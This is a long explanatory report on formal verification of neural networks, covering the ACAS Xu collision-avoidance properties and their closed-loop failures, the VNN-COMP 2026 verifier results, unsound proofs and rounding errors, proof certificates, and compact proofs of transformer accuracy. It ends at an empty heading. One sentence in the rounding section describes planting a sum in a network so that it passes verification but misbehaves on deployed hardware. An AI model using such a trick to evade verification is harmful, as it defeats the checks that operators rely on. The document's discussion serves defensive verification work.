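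1. Start with the lowest and highest value of each input.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, find the highest value its weighted sum could take, by combining each positive weight with the highest value of its input and each negative weight with the lowest. Find the lowest value in the opposite way.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the range. A range from −3 to 2, for example, becomes 0 to 2.
4. Repeat for each layer until there are bounds on the scores.

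The true values always lie within these bounds, so if the bounds satisfy the specification, the network satisfies it on every input in the region. The method is sound, but the bounds are often too loose to show whether the specification holds.

A network with one input and two neurons illustrates this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds gives only y ≤ 2. But y equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. The bound of 2 is loose because it is computed from each neuron separately, as if both could output 1 for the same x.

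Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y ≤ 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so again y ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every x in the range, which proves y ≤ 1.

Current tools often avoid such a split by using straight lines as bounds instead of single numbers. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. For a lower bound, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(x). With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y as low as −1. With equal slopes, x cancels again and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. A tool can search for good slopes by trial and improvement, and the bound is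 still valid, though looser, if the slopes are poor.

When the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the tool uses *branch and bound*. It picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes new bounds for each. A case closes when its bounds prove the property, and the search ends when every case has closed or the tool has found a counterexample. In exact arithmetic, this procedure can always reach an answer for a ReLU network, because once the splits have fixed the sign of every neuron's sum, the network is a linear function and standard methods can solve each remaining case.

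### Why some networks defeat every known method

A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of signs, far too many to try one by one. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others is, in general, *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that is quick to check. Here the certificate is the input itself, which anyone can run through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

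The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation has three parts:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- A clause with parts p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This equals 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
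- The last layer adds up the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true, so the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach that number.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the query has to exclude these. One way is to add an output x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable and require it to be 0. Between 0 and 1, this happens only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues use a different formula for this step, which fails as printed because it also admits x = 0.5. The theorem survives with the formula given here.)

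A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This limit is on time, so it is milder than Rice's theorem, under which no amount of time is enough. It also concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools gave the correct answer on all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

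Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. As far as anyone knows, there is in general no comparably short certificate that no counterexample exists, so people who rely on a proof usually have to trust the verifier that produced it.

### From days to seconds

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot represent ReLU, so Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. It temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input, then repairs these violations one at a time. If five repairs to the same neuron fail, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of that neuron's input.

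Suppose we use Reluplex to search for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5 in the two-neuron network above. It might start with every variable at 0 and raise the first neuron's output to 1.5 to make y large enough. The output then no longer matches the neuron's input, so Reluplex raises x to 1.5, which exceeds the upper limit on x. Further repairs also fail, and eventually it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of x. In both cases y is at most 1, so no such x exists.

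Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough for the bounds to settle the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the solvers solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

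The ten properties were much harder. Each applies to between one and 45 of the networks, for a total of 171 queries. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and left five unfinished. Property 3 held on all 42 networks it covers, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, took 50 hours on a single network.

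Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even if the intruder is far away. These counterexamples therefore revealed a gap in the specification. The remaining counterexample, to Property 8, revealed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

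The size of the region greatly affects how long verification takes. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues checked whether one network gave the same advisory for every input within a distance δ of a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1.

The ACAS Xu networks later became a standard benchmark. The benchmark has 186 queries, the 171 that Katz and colleagues ran plus 15 more, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, including the five that Reluplex never finished. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on most queries.

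Some of this gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, which can compute bounds for many cases at once. Better algorithms also help. α,β-CROWN uses straight-line bounds, adjusts them with the kind of gradient method used to train networks, and incorporates information from each split into the bounds.

### Collisions that the properties did not exclude

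All ten properties concern a single run of a single network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of runs, because each advisory changes the ownship's course and so changes the next input. Engineers call an analysis of this whole cycle *closed-loop*. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) carried one out for the full range of speeds and directions that the networks should handle.

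The environment assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, about ten nautical miles. A collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran avoid having to reason about the inside of the networks. They add a step that rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before these reach a network. The rounded system has only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can simply run the network on each one. To keep the number of runs manageable, they work backwards from the collisions:

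1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. With the coarsest grid, there are 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, calculate which states one second earlier would lead into it under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard the states for which the system would have given a different advisory.
4. Go back another second from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that cell. If the trail reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a collision.
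5. Replay that encounter in the original system, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure will eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original system. It usually found such a collision within a minute.

In one case, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear, and the two passed within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

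Another case is more worrying because the system caused the collision. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving away from the intruder's path. If both had flown straight from the starting positions that Bak and Tran give, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. Instead, the system advised right turns for nearly a minute, which brought the ownship back to within 254 feet of the intruder.

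A third collision probably resulted from how the system represents angles. Late in a 159-second encounter, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the value for its direction jumped from −π to π, although both describe the same direction. At that moment, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

Property 3 does not cover these encounters because it applies only at ownship speeds of 980 feet per second or more. The highest ownship speed in the collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail was 964 feet per second.

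They did prove safety for a narrower range, with the ownship's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The search covered 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes on a large server and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to the rounded system, not to the original networks, so it would cover an aircraft only if the aircraft flew with the rounding step in place.

Both results assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. This makes the collisions stronger evidence, since the prototype failed even under these favourable conditions, but it weakens the safety proof, which doesn't cover the turns a real intruder may make.

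Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, so random testing would have revealed that the prototype was unsafe. But it would have been misleading about when the prototype was unsafe, because no collision in these 150 million encounters involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 390. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, a batch contained only 0.07 collisions on average.

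An earlier closed-loop proof by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer took 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system similar to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two hours of processor time. The older method is slower, but it can allow for sensor errors and delayed reactions, which Bak and Tran's method leaves out.

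### Networks as controllers in 2026

Tool developers now compete on closed-loop problems every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks with neural networks as feedback controllers. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report also included controllers. Its benchmark designers add the physics to the network as extra layers, so that an ordinary network verifier can check the whole loop.

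One set of 80 queries concerns a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that moves in two dimensions. The verifier has to prove that the controller is stable, using a quantity V computed from the drone's state. If V falls at every step, the drone settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool answered more than nine. In these queries, a small trained network approximates the drone's motion. The proofs assume that this approximation is good enough, which the verifier does not check.

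A different benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables. It uses a network that marks some states as safe, and the verifier checks two claims over the whole state space:

- Every state that the network marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint.
- One step of control from any marked state leads to another marked state.

If both claims hold, a system that starts in a marked state always stays within the constraint, by the same induction that applied to the valve through every generation of its controller. This avoids tracing an encounter second by second, as Bak and Tran did. The hard part is finding a network that marks the right states. Three tools answered all 12 queries in this set, and half of the answers were counterexamples.

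### Evidence for aviation authorities

Katz and colleagues note that earlier methods of certifying collision avoidance included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They argue that simulation cannot prove that a network whose inputs vary continuously is free of faulty behaviour.

In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Collins also contributed a benchmark to the competition, with a description that cites the report and that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. According to Collins, a company that wants approval for a safety-critical function based on machine learning must use high-assurance design and verification methods. A crucial step is to assess whether the trained model is correct and robust, as part of showing that it has no unintended functions.

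The benchmark gives an idea of what this could involve. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from recent sensor readings. Collins specifies three kinds of property:

- Small changes in some of the readings must not change the estimate too much.
- When certain readings shift in a given direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
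- When the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a stated range.

Seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Proofs like these can support a claim that a network has no unintended functions, but only for faults someone has thought to write down. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties forbids a turn back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind. Bak and Tran found that fault because they specified only that the aircraft must not collide, a requirement much closer to what people want from the system.

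They suggest that certification could use their rounding step. Rounding makes the controller behave like a large table whose entries the networks compute on demand, and a verifier can check it by running the networks, whatever their size or design. The controller usually performs slightly worse as a result. The method also works only when a system has few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of grid points.

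## The 2026 verification competition and errors in the verifiers

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (the values learned in training), while many image classifiers have millions. In VNN-COMP 2026, the field's annual competition, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen verifiers on 3,618 queries about many kinds of network. The results are a good guide to what current tools can handle. The organisers also issued more than a thousand penalties for incorrect or unsupported verdicts, which matters to anyone who has to rely on a verifier's proof without checking it.

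### Local robustness

Many of the queries about images concern *local robustness*. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. A classifier that assigns an image x₀ to class c is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if it also assigns to c every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value change by at most one brightness level, out of the 256 in an ordinary image file, which people cannot see.

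The definition of local robustness doesn't require c to be the right class, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust everywhere. A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, and the neighbourhood can be tiny. In one set of 100 queries, a camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of them, with 93 proofs, but these proofs don't apply to a camera that moves by a centimetre.

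### Why parameter counts mislead

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, on six sets of queries.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
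| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every query about the largest network and left more than a third of those about the vision transformers open, although the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, yet it defeated most of the other tools.

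Each parameter adds one multiplication to each pass of bound computation, but a ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check. The number of such neurons depends heavily on the input region. The VGG-16 queries, for example, range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. If only one pixel varies, nearly every neuron in the first layer keeps a fixed value, because each depends on a small patch of the image and few patches contain that pixel.

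The operations in a network also affect how hard it is to verify. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from them using attention, the mechanism behind current language models. Attention multiplies quantities that all vary with the input, so fixing the signs of the neurons no longer makes the problem linear. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, reduced the models to two and three layers with three attention heads each to make them manageable. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly.

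Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons have an undecided sign, without changing any output. The two leading tools settled all 120 queries in a set that included such rewrites, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled only 94.

The share of unsettled queries also depends on which queries the benchmark's proposers choose, not only on the network. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that a basic bounding method could already handle.

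The sentence classifiers are easy to verify because most of the language processing happens before they receive any input. One dataset concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to the 30 that the classifier receives. To build a verification query, the proposers made variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the same class.

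A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type. The proof covers about 4,000 parameters but not the language model that comes before them.

### Networks trained for verification

Certified training is meant to make verification easier by penalising a network whenever its computed bounds allow a wrong answer. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or about 5%.

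These timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. Two of the classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 2/255. For the narrower network, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was both correct and locally robust on 66.0% of the images, and it timed out on 6.6%. For the wider network, it proved this for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The images that timed out may or may not be robust, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, and either could be more robust.

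Greater robustness also lowers accuracy. With a radius of 8/255, the corresponding networks classified only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the proofs covered about 35%.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out. With six minutes per query on average, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and PyRAT settled 16.

### Points, penalties and undetected errors

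A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. A tool that maximised its expected points would therefore give a verdict whenever that verdict was more than 93.75% likely to be correct, which is a low standard for a proof. The penalty is also limited, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. NeuralSAT came fourth in the main track despite 94 penalties, since 86 of them were on the sentence-classifier benchmark and affected only its score there.

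The organisers usually don't know the right answer. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A penalty can therefore mean either of two things:

- The tool claimed a proof, but another tool produced a valid counterexample. The claimed proof was false.
- The tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. Its verdict may still have been right.

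Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples under one heading, "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)". Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of the 1,135 penalties in the main track. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties, and the two leading tools found 662 valid counterexamples, so Agate had probably detected nearly all of those violations but reported them incorrectly. The other 180 penalties are spread over seven tools. The totals do not show how many of them were false proofs, which are much more dangerous for a user than an invalid counterexample.

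The competition penalizes a false "verified" verdict only if someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it has found satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It still received credit for 204 "verified" properties and only two penalties in the main track. NNV and n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a "verified" result doesn't always mean that the tool proved the property.

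On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, reported 123. ACT was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where it proved 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127. ACT received no penalty on the transformers, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed nearly all images for which a strong search could find a counterexample, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's transformer results may all be correct, but the competition had no way to confirm them and still gave ACT full marks.

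### Queries with known answers

*SoundnessBench* is a benchmark that tests whether verifiers claim false proofs. Ordinary benchmarks have no known answer to check a claimed proof against when a query is too hard for any other tool to settle. SoundnessBench therefore includes queries with hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. If a tool claims to have proved one of these queries, the counterexample shows that the claim is wrong.

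The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench queries, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and received one penalty, its only one in the main track. Vibecheck, which came second overall, found 39 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and left seven queries open. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

The networks built from 3-SAT formulas provide another test, because their maker knew in advance which formulas had a solution. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, received 14 penalties on these 100 queries, and CORA received one. A separate paper, *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), constructs queries whose answers can be derived mathematically. It reports several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in widely used verifiers.

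Tests like these can expose an unsound verifier but cannot prove that a verifier is sound.

### Rounding errors

A verifier with no bugs in the usual sense can also prove something false about the running network. Most verification mathematics treats numbers as exact, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation.

Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give a small example. The standard 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can then depend on the order:

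- (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, because each added 1 disappears in the rounding.
- (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, which is exact.

A verifier that adds in the second order computes 2⁵³ + 2 as both the lower and upper bound. If the deployed network adds in the first order, its output lies outside these "proved" bounds. The order can change when the network moves from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor. Precision also affects the result, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

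Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large, so rounding normally matters only when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin. But someone could deliberately plant such a sum in a network to make the network behave well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the deployed hardware.

Close margins do occur. In a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, PyRAT must have reported a counterexample for at least one query that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. Neither tool received a penalty.

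The 2026 rules allow for this. A counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly, but it earns full points if the network's output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property. Such a near miss doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Earlier competitions also relaxed the input constraints, which enlarged the input region and could make two contradictory answers both correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise, because the program they use to run the networks also rounds its results.

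A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by allowing for every order in which the network might add numbers. Continental reports two prototype verifiers that account for the order of operations. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes JET, a solver for graphics processors that accounts for rounding, after preliminary experiments found unsound results in several leading verifiers. PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound on ordinary processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025. Its 2026 entry had one available, so the claim may not cover all of its verdicts that year.

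Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 verification problems in plain C and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. The largest network in the set has about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they produced it by telling a language model what they wanted. Vibecheck combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. They think the solver may be new.

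In the main track, Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points out of 2,400, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries and received no penalties. nnenum, an older tool from the same group, ran without a graphics processor and came eleventh with 58 penalties.

The organisers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples in the main track by running the networks on them, so accepting these results does not require trusting its code. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. No other tool produced a counterexample that the organisers accepted as disproving one of them, even though α,β-CROWN alone reported 1,182 counterexamples. This is good evidence against frequent errors. It is weaker evidence about properties where every tool fails to find a counterexample, and weaker still about networks unlike those in the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were public before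 the final evaluation, so developers could have used them to tune their tools.

Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share methods or code. Vibecheck adjusts its bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so an error in that library could affect both tools in the same way.

All of these doubts also apply to hand-written verifiers. A user who wants to rely on a proof from Vibecheck without trusting the model that wrote it needs a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

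### Proofs that a simpler program can check

The two-neuron network from the ACAS Xu discussion computes y = |x| for x between −1 and 1. To show that y never reaches 1.5, such a certificate lists the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with a short contradiction for each. In the first case y = x, so y ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1 would together give 1.5 ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x and that each combination is valid arithmetic. It doesn't need the verifier's reason for splitting on x. In larger networks, each closed case comes with a list of multipliers, one for each linear constraint. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds them up, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false inequality, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A checker that uses exact fractions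 avoids rounding errors of its own. It may still reject a correct claim because the verifier rounded its multipliers badly, but that mistake doesn't lead it to accept a false one.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. A search that splits a million times ends with a million and one cases, and the verifier must record a contradiction for each one, which the checker must read. The checker doesn't have to search for good splits and multipliers, but a proof can still be enormous.

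A verifier can reduce this overhead by first replacing the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The certificate then needs a proof about the smaller network and a proof that the replacement is valid. Without the second proof, a bug in the replacement step would go unnoticed.

Ladner and colleagues point to growing research on such proofs, including *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs* by Duong and colleagues and *Abstraction-based proof production in formal verification of neural networks* by Elboher and colleagues. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues want it to do so eventually. A proof requirement would have exposed SobolBox's 204 unsupported claims immediately, and ACT would have had to supply proofs for its 200 verdicts on the vision transformers.

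Users now have to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and the checker can have bugs too. Researchers have used Imandra, a theorem prover that can prove properties of programs written in it, to write a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. Users still have to trust Imandra, much as mathematicians who use Lean have to trust its small core.

Everyone must also agree on what the certificate proves. Before 2026, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax. Each tool had its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen verifiers in the pipeline that uses the language, so this affects much of the field. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

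Even with a correct checker and an unambiguous specification, a certificate in exact arithmetic describes an idealised network. Applying it to a deployed network requires a bound on the hardware's rounding error and assurance that the deployed weights are the ones the verifier checked.

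## Proving a transformer's accuracy from its weights

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one chosen input. A user may want a guarantee about a whole task, such as "this network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly". *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) presents a way to prove such statements about a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The method relies on mechanistic interpretability, which means attempting to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

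Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy on a stated set of inputs. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the number of steps in the run is roughly the length of the proof.

Two programs satisfy such a theorem without any knowledge of how the network works. One always outputs 0, which is correct but *vacuous*, meaning that the bound gives no information about the accuracy. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but usually takes far too long. An explanation of the network is useful if it leads to a program that gets close to the exact figure in much less time.

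### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

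There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers, and Gross and colleagues estimate that running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each extra number multiplies the count of sequences by 64. There are 2¹²⁰ sequences of K = 20 numbers, and brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The network computes its answer in three steps:

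1. The attention circuit gives each number in the sequence a score, which can depend on the last number in the sequence. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting attention weights add up to 1.
2. The output circuit turns each number into 64 votes, one for each possible answer. The network averages these votes using the attention weights.
3. A direct path adds some further votes that depend only on the last number. The answer with the most votes wins.

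In the trained networks, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The last number and the order of the sequence have little effect on the scores. The output circuit mostly copies, so attending to the number 50 raises the logit for the answer 50 the most. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending to it most and copying it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

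Close calls are harder. In a sequence with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

### How a proof can skip most sequences

Ignoring order for now, consider a sequence whose largest number is m, whose last number is q, and whose other two numbers are a and b. The network is correct if every wrong answer w gets fewer votes than m. Multiplying the difference in votes by the total from step 1 doesn't change its sign, and turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the sequence:

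T(m) + T(q) + T(a) + T(b)

Each term depends on its own number and on m, q and w, but not on the rest of the sequence. The network is correct if this sum is negative for every w.

If we replace b with a second a, the sum becomes T(m) + T(q) + 2T(a). If we replace a with a second b, it becomes T(m) + T(q) + 2T(b). The original sum is the average of these two, so if both are negative, it is negative too. A program that has checked the two sequences with repeated numbers can skip the mixed one.

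The program therefore needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are 89,440 ways to choose these, with a few cases for each, depending on how often the other value appears. The program assumes the worst order for each case instead of trying them all. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

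The missing 4.6 percentage points result from skipping cases. If the sequence with two a's fails, the program also counts the mixed sequence as a failure, even though the average of the two sums might still be negative. It also counts a sequence as wrong if the network could fail on the worst order, even if it succeeds on the actual one.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, a program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst contribution to the output that any of them could make. It then counts the network as wrong on sequences with another number too close to the largest. About 23% of all sequences contain a number between 1 and 4 below the largest, so a proof that counted all of these as wrong could guarantee at most 77% accuracy, however accurate the network was.

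### Length against tightness

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of shorter, "sub-cubic" proofs. They also tested these strategies on 604 more networks, with K = 5, 10 and 20. The table gives average results for two values of K.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 20 |
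|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | none (sampling suggests 99.5%) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |

The results for K = 20 are the best argument for the method. Running the network on all 2¹²⁰ sequences is infeasible, but the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy over all of them.

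The last two rows differ by a piece of algebra. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two of the three variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately may use a different y for each. If f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and g is the other way round, the separate minima add up to 0, although the true sum is always 10. Averaging g over z and moving that average into the first term makes both parts use the same y. For K = 4, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

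The bounds also tend to be tighter for networks that fit the explanation better. Some of the proofs approximate the attention scores with a pattern that depends only on a number's size. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, differences in how closely the networks match this pattern account for 41% of the variation in the bound.

### What the percentage covers

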